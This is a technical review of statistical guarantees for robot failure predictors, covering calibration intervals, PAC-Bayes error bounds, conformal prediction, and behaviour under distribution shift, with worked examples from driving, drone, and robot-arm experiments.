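Mao and colleagues wanted an interval that contains the true chance of safety for the current images, but their theorem covers the average over N examples from a bin. Suppose every prediction in a bin is 0.80. Two thirds of the examples are clear views with a true chance of 0.95, and one third are dim views with a true chance of 0.50. The average true chance is 0.80, so the gap is close to zero and c is about 0.025. The resulting interval, from 0.775 to 0.825, contains the bin's average but not the true chance for any scene in it.

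The bound also depends on N, which the designer chooses. In the earlier example with an average prediction of 0.83, c is about 0.05 for N = 1,000 and 0.10 for N = 100. For N = 1, c is 0.83, because one moment in five is unsafe and the gap at those moments equals the whole prediction.

The theorem applies to one more resample from the same bin, not to new drives. The article states that the guarantee is relative to the fixed binned dataset. Suppose 40 of the 50 examples in a bin were safe, but the true rate for such predictions is 70%. Chance alone produces a share at least this high about 8% of the time. The resamples will centre on 80%, however many the team draws. If the mean prediction is 0.83, the interval will again be about 0.78 to 0.88, which excludes the true rate. The interval doesn't account for the difference between the bin and the population, because resampling only measures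 how much the draws differ from the bin.

This problem is small when a bin holds many independent examples. With 6,000 such examples and a true rate of 80%, the observed share has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and the bound for N = 1,000 already allows for more variation than that. The method's practical value therefore depends on whether the examples are independent. It also depends on whether new scenes resemble the old ones, because each bin's bound is fixed, so an unfamiliar scene with a score of 0.99 gets the same bound as a familiar one with that score.

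### Are the examples independent?

The 2025 article states that each example comes from an independent trajectory, but its account of the data makes this doubtful. The team divided the 420,000 racing-car examples at random into four sets, and the article does not describe taking only one example from each run. Because an example consists of 15 images and a label from up to 180 steps later, taking one per run would have required about 80 million simulated steps for the racing car alone, and thousands of separate drives for the physical Donkey Car.

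If many examples came from the same runs, the effective amount of data is much smaller than the number of examples. Suppose the 6,000 examples in a bin came from 60 runs, and all examples from the same run had the same outcome. The observed share would then have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, ten times as large as if the examples were independent.

The coverage test would not reveal this. A random split puts neighbouring moments from one run into both the validation and the test data, so the two sets resemble each other more than either resembles a new run. Coverage of 96% on such a test set may not hold on a new run. A sounder procedure would split the data by whole runs, as the 2026 Donkey Car study did, and also resample whole runs.

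### Calibrated but uninformative

As noted in the first section, a predictor that always outputs the average rate is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish safe moments from unsafe ones. That ability is called discrimination, and AUROC measures it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 moments are safe. Predictor A always outputs a 0.9 probability of safety. Predictor B outputs 0.99 for 800 moments, of which 792 are safe, and 0.54 for the other 200, of which 108 are safe. Predictor C separates the same two groups but outputs 0.60 for the first and 0.10 for the second.

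| Predictor | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.9 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| B: 0.99 or 0.54 | 0 | 0.058 | 0.90 |
| C: 0.60 or 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.218 | 0.90 |

C has the worst ECE and Brier score, but it contains the same information as B, and isotonic regression on enough data would turn its outputs into B's. This kind of correction cannot improve A, because A gives every moment the same score.

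The racing-car results from 2023 show the same difference. After correction, the ECE of Mao and colleagues' monolithic LSTM was 0.003 at 20 steps and 0.018 at 200 steps, so calibration stayed good. But the probabilities became less informative about which drives would fail, as the Brier score rose from 0.029 to 0.195, not far from the 0.25 that a constant output of 0.5 would get.

Mao and colleagues conclude from their low calibration errors that predicting a probability is easier than predicting a label at long horizons. This is true in the sense that a predictor with little information can still be calibrated by staying close to the average rate, but predicting a probability instead of a label does not make hazards any easier to find.

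### When a chance is more useful than a label

A calibrated probability is most useful when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose a crash is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, and stopping always prevents the crash. The car should then stop whenever the probability of a crash is above about 1 in 50, or the probability of safety is below about 0.98.

With a label threshold of 0.5, predictor B would label all 1,000 moments safe and miss all 100 hazards, which is as bad as 5,000 stops. With a threshold of 0.98, the car stops at the 200 moments scored 0.54 and crashes in 8 of the remaining 800, which is equivalent to 200 + 8 × 50 = 600 stops. Scores from predictors A and C never reach 0.98, so with either one the car would stop at all 1,000 moments. Always stopping is the best result possible with A. C can do better, but its scores need calibration before it makes sense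 to set a threshold from the relative harm of crashes and stops.

A team can skip calibration and choose the threshold directly from recorded runs, as with the driving alarm in the first section. Any threshold between 0.10 and 0.60 would make C as good as B. But calibrated probabilities let the team change the threshold without new data. If a person steps onto the track and a crash becomes 200 times as bad as a stop, the threshold rises to 0.995, and the car should stop even when its predicted probability of staying safe is 0.99.

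A cautious designer would compare the lower end of the interval with the threshold, which requires very narrow bounds. With the racing car's mean bound of 0.0924, a predicted chance of 0.99 has a lower end of about 0.90, so a car with a threshold of 0.98 would never move. Bounds can be narrower for predictions near 1, where outcomes vary less. In a perfectly calibrated bin at 0.99, resamples of size 1,000 give a bound of about 0.006, which is just narrow enough. Resamples of size 100, as in the cart-pole experiments, give a bound of about 0.02, which is too wide.

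## Error bounds for new environments from the same distribution

The resampled bounds in the previous section apply to a fixed set of recordings, but an engineer who sends a drone into an unfamiliar room needs a bound for new environments. Farid and colleagues derived one in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2022), the founding work on image-based failure predictors with such guarantees. Their bound limits how often the predictor will be wrong in a new environment, provided that environment comes from the same distribution as the training environments. The controller can be a black box, and the designer needs independent samples from the distribution but no other knowledge of it.

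### One run, one data point

An environment here means everything outside the robot, such as the positions of the obstacles or the mugs on a table. The team draws N environments independently and runs the controller once in each. The predictor outputs "success" or "failure" at every step, and each run gets a single error value. The error is 1 if the run failed and the predictor had not output "failure" beforehand, or if the run succeeded but the predictor output "failure" at any step. Otherwise the error is 0.

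The N error values are independent because the environments are independent, even though the images within a run are not. Failure prediction can therefore be treated as ordinary supervised learning, with each environment serving as one labelled example, so theorems about independent examples apply.

This definition of error doesn't account for how early the alarm comes. An alarm one frame before a crash counts as correct, yet the drone in the experiments took about half a second to stop, or ten steps at 20 images per second. The team trained the network to predict ten steps ahead, but the bound doesn't guarantee that an alarm leaves enough time to stop. A designer could fix this by counting an alarm as correct only if it comes at least ten steps before the failure. The theorem would still hold, because it applies to any error between 0 and 1.

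### The PAC-Bayes bound

A predictor may do well on its training environments because it has memorised them. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") accounts for this by comparing two probability distributions over predictors. The designer fixes the prior before using the N environments, and training on those environments produces the posterior. In Farid and colleagues' work, both are normal distributions over the network's weights, with a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. The team draws one set of weights from the posterior to get a working predictor.

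With a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments,

expected error ≤ training error + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

Both errors are averages over predictors drawn from the posterior. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior differs from the prior. It is the average, over the posterior, of the logarithm of the ratio of the posterior density to the prior density, and it is zero if the two distributions are identical. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review, summarises the principle that a model is more likely to generalise if it achieves a low training loss without becoming too specialised to a finite dataset.

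If the mean of one weight moves by s standard deviations and its spread stays the same, that weight adds s²/2 to the KL. In a network with a million weights, if each mean moves by 0.01 standard deviations, the KL is 50. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the square-root term is 0.055. If each mean moves by 0.1 standard deviations, the KL is 5,000 and the term is 0.50, which makes the bound useless.

The bound holds even with a poor prior, but the posterior then has to move further from that prior. The team therefore also trains the prior, on a separate set of environments. The bound remains valid because the prior has to be independent only of the N environments used to compute it.

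Even if the KL divergence is zero, using N = 10,000 environments and δ = 0.01 leaves a term of √(ln(2 × 100/0.01)/20,000), or about 0.022. This form of the bound therefore can't go below 2.2%, even for a predictor that made no mistakes in training. The term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so reducing it to one in a million would take about 10¹³ environments. At one run per second, collecting them would take more than 300,000 years.

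Other forms of the bound shrink faster when the training error is near zero. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) states one from 2001, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. It limits the divergence between the training error and the true error, treated as the probabilities of two biased coins, to

(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / N

With no training errors and a KL of zero, the bound for 10,000 environments is 0.001 instead of 0.022. A bound of one in a million would take about 13.5 million environments, still a lot but far fewer than 10¹³. The advantage mostly disappears once the predictor makes training errors. At a training error of 10%, the bound is 11.4% instead of 12.2%.

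For a neural network, nobody can calculate the training error exactly, because it is an average over infinitely many sets of weights. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) points out that an upper limit on this error is enough, because the bound increases with the training error. A designer estimates this limit from a finite number of sampled networks, which makes the final bound slightly looser.

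### Why overall error is a poor target

In the toy problem from the first section, the system fails when an observation and a hidden disturbance add up to at least 1, and the most accurate predictor never raises an alarm. Farid and colleagues also vary this threshold, c. The most accurate predictor raises an alarm whenever the observation alone is at least c, with these results:

| Threshold c | Share of cases that fail | Overall error | Missed-hazard rate | False-alarm rate |
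|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 22% | 44% | 13% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 100% | 0% |

As failures become rarer, the predictor's overall error falls, but the predictor misses a growing share of the failures. More data would not fix this, because the predictor already has the lowest possible overall error.

Farid and colleagues therefore let the designer weight the two error rates separately:

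(1 − λ) × missed-hazard rate + λ × false-alarm rate

With c = 1 and equal weights (λ = 0.5), the best predictor raises an alarm at any observation above 0.25. It misses 6% of failures but raises false alarms in 29% of safe cases. Its overall error is 27%, more than twice that of the predictor that never raises an alarm.

Bounding this weighted error is harder because each rate is a fraction of the failures or of the successes, and the true proportions of these are unknown. The team replaces each proportion with a lower limit that holds with high probability, then adds a term to cover the difference. For the missed-hazard rate alone (λ = 0), when failures are the rarer outcome, the bound adds

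(5/3) √[(1 − p) ln(2/δ) / (Np)] + R/p

to the rate measured in training. Here p is the lower limit on the share of runs that fail, and R is the square-root term from the original bound. With 10,000 environments, δ = 0.01, a KL of zero and p = 0.25, the two parts are 0.066 and 0.089, for a total of 0.155. With p = 0.03, the total is 0.96, so the bound says almost nothing.

According to Farid and colleagues, a given confidence level requires only a fixed number of examples of the rarer class. The first part of the formula fits this claim because it depends mainly on Np, the number of failures, but the second part does not. With 2,500 failures, the second part is 0.089 if 25% of runs fail and 0.48 if only 1% fail, even though the team has recorded 250,000 runs in the latter case.

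A simpler method does achieve what they describe. A designer can apply the original theorem to the failed runs alone, because those runs are independent samples from the environments in which the controller fails. With 2,500 failures and a KL divergence of zero, the added term is 0.043, whatever the failure rate. The same method works for false alarms if the designer uses only the successful runs and divides δ between the two bounds.

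Collecting enough failures is still difficult when the controller rarely fails. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may need very many samples if the controller succeeds 99.9% of the time.

### The drone and the robot arm

The drone's controller is a neural network that takes a depth image as input and selects one of several prerecorded manoeuvres. The predictor takes the four most recent depth images. The team placed obstacles at random in the standard setting, and in the harder setting added more behind them, where the drone can't see them from its starting point. The team used 10,000 simulated environments to train the prior and another 10,000 to train the posterior and compute the bound.

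*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* also tests a robot arm that has to lift one of three mugs. A run fails if the arm does not lift the mug or if the gripper presses on it with more than 20 newtons of force before grasping it. The simulated mugs are rescaled and recoloured versions of 50 digital models. The paper tests three versions of the controller, saved at different points in its training, and uses 5,000 environments for the prior and 5,000 for the posterior.

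| Setting | Controller's failure rate (simulation) | Bound on error | Error in simulation | Error in real trials | Real failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, standard | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 0 of 2 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 (13.3%) | 0 of 9 |
| Arm, best controller | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 (6.7%) | 0 of 4 |
| Arm, middle controller | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 (13.3%) | 1 of 7 |
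| Arm, weakest controller | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 (13.3%) | 1 of 12 |

In simulation, the error on new environments was below the bound in all five settings, by only 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points. With δ = 0.01, the original formula adds 2.2 points for the drone and 3.1 for the arm even when the KL is zero. The posterior therefore probably stayed close to the prior, which would mean that most of the learning came from the first set of environments.

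A plain test on held-out environments might have given a tighter bound. If the team had trained the drone's predictor on only the first 10,000 environments, tested it on the other 10,000 and found the same 10.1% error, a standard binomial calculation would have put the true error below about 10.8% with 99% confidence. The published bound is 12.8%. PAC-Bayes can also use the second set to improve the predictor, but this helps only if the improvement outweighs the looser bound.

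The bounds in the table also combine misses and false alarms. For the drone in the standard setting, an error of 12.8% could consist entirely of misses. The drone crashes in 25.3% of environments, so the predictor could miss half of the crashes and still meet the bound. For the arm's best controller, the predictor could miss 70% of the failures. Farid and colleagues therefore also compute separate bounds on the miss and false-alarm rates, and report that the measured rates follow these bounds closely.

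### What the real trials can show

The real error exceeded the bound only for the arm with the middle controller, at 13.3% compared with 13.0%. This is weak evidence against the bound, because one fewer error would have lowered the rate to 10%. If the true error were the 10.1% measured in simulation, four or more errors in 30 trials would occur about 36% of the time. Farid and colleagues suggest that the result may be due to the small number of trials and to differences between real and simulated images.

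Strictly speaking, the bound does not apply to the real trials, because the team drew the training environments from a simulator. The arm's 30 trials per controller also used only six fixed sets of three mugs, so they covered less variety than 30 independent environments would. The drone trials used a real drone, but software generated the depth images from the positions of the drone and obstacles, which a motion-capture system measured. These trials therefore provide little evidence of how well the predictor would work with glare or blur.

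The drone's predictor missed none of the 11 real failures. When it stopped a flight, the team repeated the flight without the predictor to see whether the drone would have crashed. A predictor with a true miss rate of 24% would still catch all 11 failures with a probability of 0.76¹¹, or about 5%, so the trials rule out only miss rates above about 24% at 95% confidence. For the arm, pooling the three controllers gives two misses in 23 failures and a similar limit of about 25%.

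In the drone trials, the team flew one selected predictor in each setting. The theorem bounds only the average over predictors drawn from the posterior, and an individual predictor can be worse than that average. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) uses a less common version of the theory that applies to a single draw from the posterior. It certifies controllers instead of failure predictors, but a drone that carries one fixed network needs the same kind of guarantee.

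### Comparison with conformal prediction

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) had already proposed a warning system with a guaranteed miss rate. Like the driving alarm in the first section, it uses a threshold calibrated on dangerous situations. They ask whether 30 such situations can be enough to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%.

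A predictor with a miss rate of 5% would catch all 30 failures in a test with probability 0.95³⁰, or 21%, so a perfect score could easily be luck. To rule out a miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence, the predictor would have to catch all 59 failures in a test with that many.

Conformal prediction nevertheless gives a guarantee with 30 failures. The required rank is 31 × 0.95, rounded up to 30, so the threshold catches every calibration failure. A new failure is missed only if its safety score is higher than all 30 calibration scores, which has a probability of 1 in 31, or 3.2%. This is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. For 21% of those sets, the true miss rate is above 5%.

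A larger calibration set does not necessarily reduce the chance that the miss rate exceeds the target. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives the exact distribution of the true success rate across calibration sets when scores have no ties. For the driving alarm with 99 failed runs, about 44% of calibration sets lead to a miss rate above the 5% target, though usually not far above it. Similarly, when Farid and colleagues applied conformal prediction to their toy problem, the average miss rate met the target, but many individual predictors exceeded it.

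A PAC-Bayes bound instead holds for the team's own dataset with probability 1 − δ, and the designer can make δ smaller. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) gives a simple way to get the same kind of guarantee from split conformal prediction, which amounts to choosing a stricter rank. With 99 failed runs, the designer takes the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th. The chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% then falls from 44% to just under 4%, but there are more false alarms. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) describes a related result, in which a miss rate far above the target becomes very unlikely as the calibration set grows. Farid and colleagues later wrote that a version of conformal prediction with this kind of guarantee is computationally intractable except in very simple settings, which is too pessimistic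 for split conformal prediction.

A guarantee for each individual image is much harder to obtain. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) notes that earlier research on such guarantees relied on approximate definitions, or on bounds that need very large samples or assumptions about the data.

Split conformal prediction uses calibration data only to set a threshold. PAC-Bayes can cover the training of the whole network, but the KL term loosens its bound. According to Farid and colleagues, the conformal guarantee tightens roughly as 1/N, compared with 1/√N for their PAC-Bayes bound.

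Conformal prediction also makes a weaker assumption about future use. Luo and colleagues give the example of several moments from one drive, which are not independent but can each be exchangeable with the calibration data. Each moment then has a low chance of a missed warning, although the misses may occur together. This hardly matters to a driver who will face at most one collision, but a company with a large fleet could have many missed warnings at once. Luo and colleagues found little correlation between misses in two real driving datasets.

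### Later work

Several recent failure predictors for robot arms set their conformal thresholds on successful runs alone, which does not bound the miss rate (see the third section). *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) introduces another such predictor, FIPER, which looks for a series of unfamiliar observations together with high uncertainty about the next actions. It needs only a few successful runs for training and calibration. Agia says a guarantee on detection would require failed runs as well. Podolinsky and colleagues use failed runs in their Learn-then-Test calibration.

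*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) extends PAC-Bayes to environments that differ from the training distribution by adding a penalty of L × ρ to the bound. ρ is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of disturbances in training and in use, which is the average distance the training disturbances would have to move to match those in use. L is the most that the controller's loss can change per unit of movement. For example, if L = 2 and ρ = 0.05, the bound on the loss rises by 0.1. The penalty is smaller for controllers that are less sensitive to disturbances, so training can favour them.

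Herceg and Antunes work this out for linear systems, where they can compute an upper bound on L from the controller, and test their method on a numerical example. The method does not apply directly to a failure predictor that uses camera images, because the predictor's error jumps from 0 to 1 when a small change in the scene turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, so no finite L exists. The designer would also need a meaningful way to measure the distance between images, and would have to know how far the new scenes are from the old ones.

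## How predictors behave in scenes unlike their training data

The error bounds in the previous section hold only for new environments from the same distribution as the training environments. A robot in use will eventually meet conditions outside that distribution, such as a dirty lens, worn steering or a suitcase left in its way. Evidence about such cases comes mainly from experiments in which researchers deliberately disturb a robot and check whether its predictor still works or at least makes less confident predictions.

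### Where a shift comes from

Some shifts, such as a dirty lens, change only the observation model o. Others, such as a worn steering servo, change only the dynamics f. With a worn servo, the car no longer goes where the controller steers it, but each camera image can look normal, so a detector that examines single images should have trouble noticing the fault.

The meaning of a scene can change while the picture quality and physics stay the same. A suitcase on the track may be sharp, well lit and no more colourful than the floor, so a pixel-based score may barely change. Mao and colleagues expect their pixel-based score to miss out-of-place objects and unfamiliar layouts. They suggest that a vision-language model could supply a separate score for these, but have not tested this. For a VLA, the shift can also come from the wording of the instruction.

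A composite predictor can also create a shift by itself, as described in the second section. Its distorted forecasts can differ from the evaluator's training images even when the track and lighting are familiar.

### Adapting the evaluator to distorted forecasts

To help the evaluator read distorted forecasts, Mao and colleagues used marginal entropy minimisation (MEMO), an existing method that adapts a network to a single input without labels. The program first makes several altered copies of the forecast image, for example by rotating it, shifting it or changing its contrast. The evaluator scores every copy, and the program averages the scores to get a probability p that the image shows a safe state. It then computes the entropy of this average:

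H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

H is largest, at 0.69, when p is 0.5, and zero when p is 0 or 1. If four copies score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, then p is 0.7 and H is 0.61. The program adjusts the evaluator's weights by one small step to lower H, which here means raising p. The adapted evaluator then labels the original image. If that image had scored 0.4 before because of its particular appearance, it may now score above 0.5, which changes the label from unsafe to safe.

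The article's text calls this loss the negative entropy, but its formula gives the entropy itself. Anyone reproducing the method should follow the formula, because minimising the negative entropy would make the evaluator less certain.

The table shows the image evaluator's results with and without MEMO. The distorted images are the 500 hand-labelled forecasts per testbed from the second section.

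| Testbed | F1, real images | F1, distorted forecasts | Missed hazards, distorted forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 99.56% → 97.13% | 63.94% → 81.65% | 52.78% → 7.07% |
| Cart pole | 99.66% → 99.06% | 67.21% → 76.52% | 21.51% → 16.72% |
| Donkey Car | 96.20% → 96.05% | 93.03% → 94.14% | 18.25% → 9.15% |

The racing car gained most. If half of its distorted images were unsafe, the false-alarm rate would be about 28% without MEMO and 26% with it, so nearly all of the improvement would have come from recognising more of the unsafe images. Using an evaluator of latent states instead, without adaptation, raised the F1 score on these images only to 65.73%. The loss on real images was small, at 2.4 points for the racing car and less than one point for the other two.

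The choice of alterations may have limited the gain on the cart pole. The system is safe only while the pole is within 6 degrees of vertical, so rotating the image by 10 degrees can make a safe state look unsafe. When copies disagree for this reason, the disagreement is not evidence of distortion.

### How rewarding confidence can entrench an error

MEMO's adjustment always moves p away from 0.5, toward whichever end is closer. If the evaluator classifies most copies correctly, this corrects an occasional mistake. If it misclassifies most of them, the adjustment makes it more confident in the wrong label. The entropy does not depend on what happened to the car, and it is 0.10 whether p is 0.98 or 0.02.

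MEMO also cannot correct a clear forecast of the wrong future. Suppose the car is about to run off the track, but the forecast image shows it in the middle. Every altered copy of that image also shows the car on the track, so p might be 0.9, and the adjustment pushes it higher. The test on distorted forecasts would not reveal this problem, because people labelled those images by hand, presumably according to what each image showed and not what the car did next.

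Errors could also accumulate if the evaluator keeps its adjusted weights, because one wrong adjustment would make the same mistake more likely on the next image. Mao and colleagues call the adaptation "per-sample", which suggests that each image starts from the original weights, but elsewhere they describe an evaluator that adapts continuously.

### Two anomaly scores for the Donkey Car

In their 2026 Donkey Car study, Mao and colleagues did nearly the opposite of MEMO. They left the predictor's weights unchanged and lowered its confidence whenever something seemed unusual. The predictor is a CNN that takes a single image. A separate world model, trained only on ordinary drives, supplies two anomaly scores between 0 and 1.

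The perception score ρ measures how badly the world model's autoencoder reconstructs the camera images. An autoencoder that has seen only sharp, well-lit images of the track usually reproduces dark or blurred ones poorly. The program averages the squared error per pixel over the last 100 frames, subtracts the average for ordinary drives and divides by twice the standard deviation for those drives. It then clips the result to the range 0 to 1. If the error on ordinary drives averages 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.002, an error of 0.012 gives ρ = 0.5, and an error of 0.014 or more gives ρ = 1.

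Because of this cap, the score does not distinguish a moderate disturbance from an extreme one. Averaging over 100 frames smooths out flicker from the camera's automatic exposure, but it also delays the reaction, because ten frames after a fault begins, only a tenth of the window shows its effects.

The dynamics score δ combines 12 numbers. Three measure how uncertain the world model is about the next 50 steps. To get these, the program repeats the forecast with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) and measures how much the results vary. Six more describe the steering, such as how long the car holds the same angle and how often it reverses direction. The other three cover rapid jitter in the steering and how closely and how soon the images respond to it. The score is the Mahalanobis distance of all 12 numbers from their usual values, rescaled as ρ is.

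### A temperature that rises with the anomaly

Before applying the scores, the program averages the predictor's output over nine versions of the current image: the original and eight copies with slightly different contrast, colour saturation and noise. This is called test-time augmentation. Unlike MEMO, it doesn't change any weights. If the versions get very different scores, their average tends to fall near the middle.

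The program then applies temperature scaling, but with a temperature that varies from moment to moment:

T = Tₖ exp(w_ρ ρ + w_δ δ)

Tₖ is a base temperature for each horizon, and the weights w_ρ and w_δ are zero or more. When both scores are zero, this is ordinary temperature scaling. Suppose Tₖ is 1 and both weights are 0.69, so a score of 1 doubles the temperature. A prediction of 0.90 stays at 0.90 when both scores are 0, falls to 0.75 when one of them is 1, and falls to 0.63 when both are 1.

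Low predictions also move toward 0.5, so when the images look strange, the predictor gives a higher chance of safety to a car it expects to leave the track. Changing the temperature never moves a prediction across 0.5, so it catches no additional hazards when the label threshold is 0.5. It is more useful with a strict alarm threshold, such as the 0.98 in the fifth section, where raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 moves a prediction of 0.99 below the threshold and triggers an alarm.

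The team fitted the base temperatures on ordinary drives, then fitted the two weights on a mixture of ordinary and artificially altered recordings. The image alterations included fog, frost and pixelation. To alter the dynamics, the team shifted the recorded commands in time, swapped them with commands from another drive or dropped every second frame. It left out changes in brightness, contrast and blur, as well as noisy commands, delays and frozen images, so that the final test would use new kinds of faults.

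### Results under four unseen faults

The test covered 37 drives and 22,253 frames. Two of the faults darkened or blurred the images before they reached the controller. The "bias" fault added random noise to the steering and throttle commands. The "latency" fault delayed the processing and sometimes froze the image.

The table gives the predictor's AUROC and the expected calibration error (ECE) of several methods, averaged over horizons. Density-aware calibration (DAC), the best existing method in the comparison, raises the temperature when the predictor's features for an image are far from those of familiar images. The last column gives the approximate ECE of a predictor that always outputs 0.5, calculated from the share of safe frames.

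| Fault | Safe frames | AUROC | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, DAC | ECE, anomaly-informed | ECE, always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 63.4% | 0.676 | 0.365 | 0.266 | 0.165 | 0.134 |
| Blur | 70.7% | 0.774 | 0.221 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.207 |
| Bias | 47.6% | 0.763 | 0.251 | 0.152 | 0.076 | 0.024 |
| Latency | 42.6% | 0.756 | 0.259 | 0.181 | 0.127 | 0.074 |
| Average | – | 0.742 | 0.274 | 0.184 | 0.116 | 0.110 |

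Every fault made the predictor much worse at separating safe moments from unsafe ones than it was on ordinary drives, where its AUROC was 0.944. The new method had an average calibration error of 0.116, 37% lower than DAC's 0.184. Ordinary temperature scaling had an error of 0.218.

The last column shows that, on average, the new method's calibration error is no lower than that of always predicting 0.5. The method's predictions are still more useful than a constant because the underlying predictor can partly separate safe from unsafe moments. But much of the improvement probably comes from moving predictions toward 0.5 on test sets where roughly half of the frames are safe. If 95% of moments were safe, this could increase the error. For example, doubling the temperature would change a correct prediction of 0.95 to 0.81.

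The method's calibration error on ordinary held-out drives was 0.121, so it was no better calibrated in familiar conditions than under the faults.

Test-time augmentation accounts for much of the gain. With ordinary temperature scaling, its error was 0.162, lower than DAC's. Adding the dynamics score reduced the error to 0.148, and adding either the perception score alone or both scores reduced it to 0.116. Mao and colleagues report that the improvement over DAC is statistically significant, but the 20 comparisons come from four faults and five random splits of the calibration data. Every split used the same test drives, so the significance test does not measure how the method would perform on another car.

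### Why the camera revealed faults in the steering

The perception score separated frames with steering noise from ordinary frames with an AUROC of 0.813, and frames with latency with an AUROC of 0.809. The team had expected image anomalies to miss these faults in the dynamics. The dynamics score had lower AUROCs of 0.669 for steering noise and 0.558 for latency. Combining the two scores raised the AUROC for steering noise to 0.843 but made almost no difference for latency.

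Mao and colleagues attribute this to the closed loop between the camera and the wheels. A car with noisy steering drifts off its usual line, so the camera records the track from positions and angles that are missing from the ordinary drives. The autoencoder reconstructs these views badly, so the fault in the dynamics appears as an anomaly in the images.

This explanation implies that the perception score reacts only after the fault has changed the car's path, when the car may already be at the edge of the track. An AUROC over all frames does not measure how soon the score rises after a fault begins. Some faults may also not show in the images until it is too late. On a straight road, for example, worn brakes would have no visible effect until the car needed to stop. Mao and colleagues therefore recommend the dynamics score for faults that do not affect the camera images.

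For a car like this one, though, a designer could reasonably leave out the dynamics score. The full calculation for one image takes 525 milliseconds when it starts from scratch, and Monte Carlo dropout takes 279 of those. The true time may be longer, because the measurement used three dropout runs and the score is defined with 20. The safety prediction with its nine image versions takes about 15 milliseconds, and the anomaly scores can be updated less often in the background.

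All 37 drives used the same car and the track where the team had collected its training data. The study therefore tests new faults but not new places. In another building, the autoencoder would probably reconstruct every image badly, so the perception score would stay at 1 and the formula would pull all predictions toward 0.5, however well the controller drove.

The method also assumes that, once the raw prediction and the two scores are known, the true chance of safety is about the same whatever caused the anomaly. That seems unlikely to hold in general. A new carpet and a failing camera could produce the same perception score, but only the camera fault would leave the controller without usable images.

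### Do error intervals widen by themselves?

In the 2025 article, Mao and colleagues relied on their conformal intervals for drives unlike the training data. They expected the predicted chance of safety to reflect greater uncertainty on such drives, which would widen the interval around it. But their algorithm fixes each bin's bound in advance (see the fifth section), so the interval can widen only if the predictor becomes less confident and its output falls into a bin with a larger bound.

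Mao and colleagues' 2026 measurements suggest that the CNN's confidence, meaning the larger of its two class probabilities, hardly separates disturbed frames from ordinary ones. Its average AUROC was 0.542, close to chance, compared with 0.830 for the perception score. The AUROC for the entropy of the CNN's output was about the same, at 0.543.

Predictors that use several images may detect a shift more readily than this CNN did, but the intervals themselves have no mechanism for adjusting to one.

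### Early warnings from OpenVLA

Detectors that use a VLA's internal features lose accuracy on unseen tasks, as the third section showed. Other experiments keep the tasks the same but alter the camera image. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the simulated image with a black rectangle, and OpenVLA's success rate on five tasks fell from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear probe on one layer of the network to recognise the last steps before a failure.

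Within failed runs, the probe separated these steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much the robot's actions changed under small image disturbances scored 0.496. But the test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the training runs, so the probe may have learned features of these particular episodes. It may also have learned how late in the run each step came. When none of the automatic failure checks fired, the final timeout was labelled as the moment of failure.

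The same probe, without retraining, reached only 0.689 when the camera image jittered instead. This is better than chance, so the probe had learned more than how to recognise the black rectangle. A third disturbance, a change in the colours, could not test the probe because all 100 runs succeeded. That result is hard to reconcile with the 43 failures in 100 undisturbed runs.

Despite its high AUROC, the probe also raised an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed run, even though Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from such runs. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since many of the runs failed. But an operator who receives more than three warnings in a typical run will probably start ignoring them.

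### Calibrating on disturbed runs

A designer who can guess what kinds of shift to expect can also include them in the data. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAFECAST* for the SAFE probe from the third section. They reran the controllers with distracting objects, cluttered backgrounds or reworded instructions, then added these runs to the probe's training and calibration data.

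The team tested the result on a real arm and on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that alters familiar tasks in seven ways, such as moving the camera or changing the lighting. The table gives F1 scores with failure as the positive class, averaged over nine alarm settings. The "always failure" column gives the scores of a detector that flags every run.

| Controller and setting | Always "failure" | SAFE | SAFECAST |
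|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π₀, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π₀-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The disturbed data helped in every setting, but the gain for OpenVLA was small. For π₀ on the real arm, both probes scored below the detector that flags every run. That detector scores well because about 58% of the runs failed and F1 does not count successful runs that are correctly left unflagged. It would be useless in practice, but the comparison shows that the probes missed many failures.

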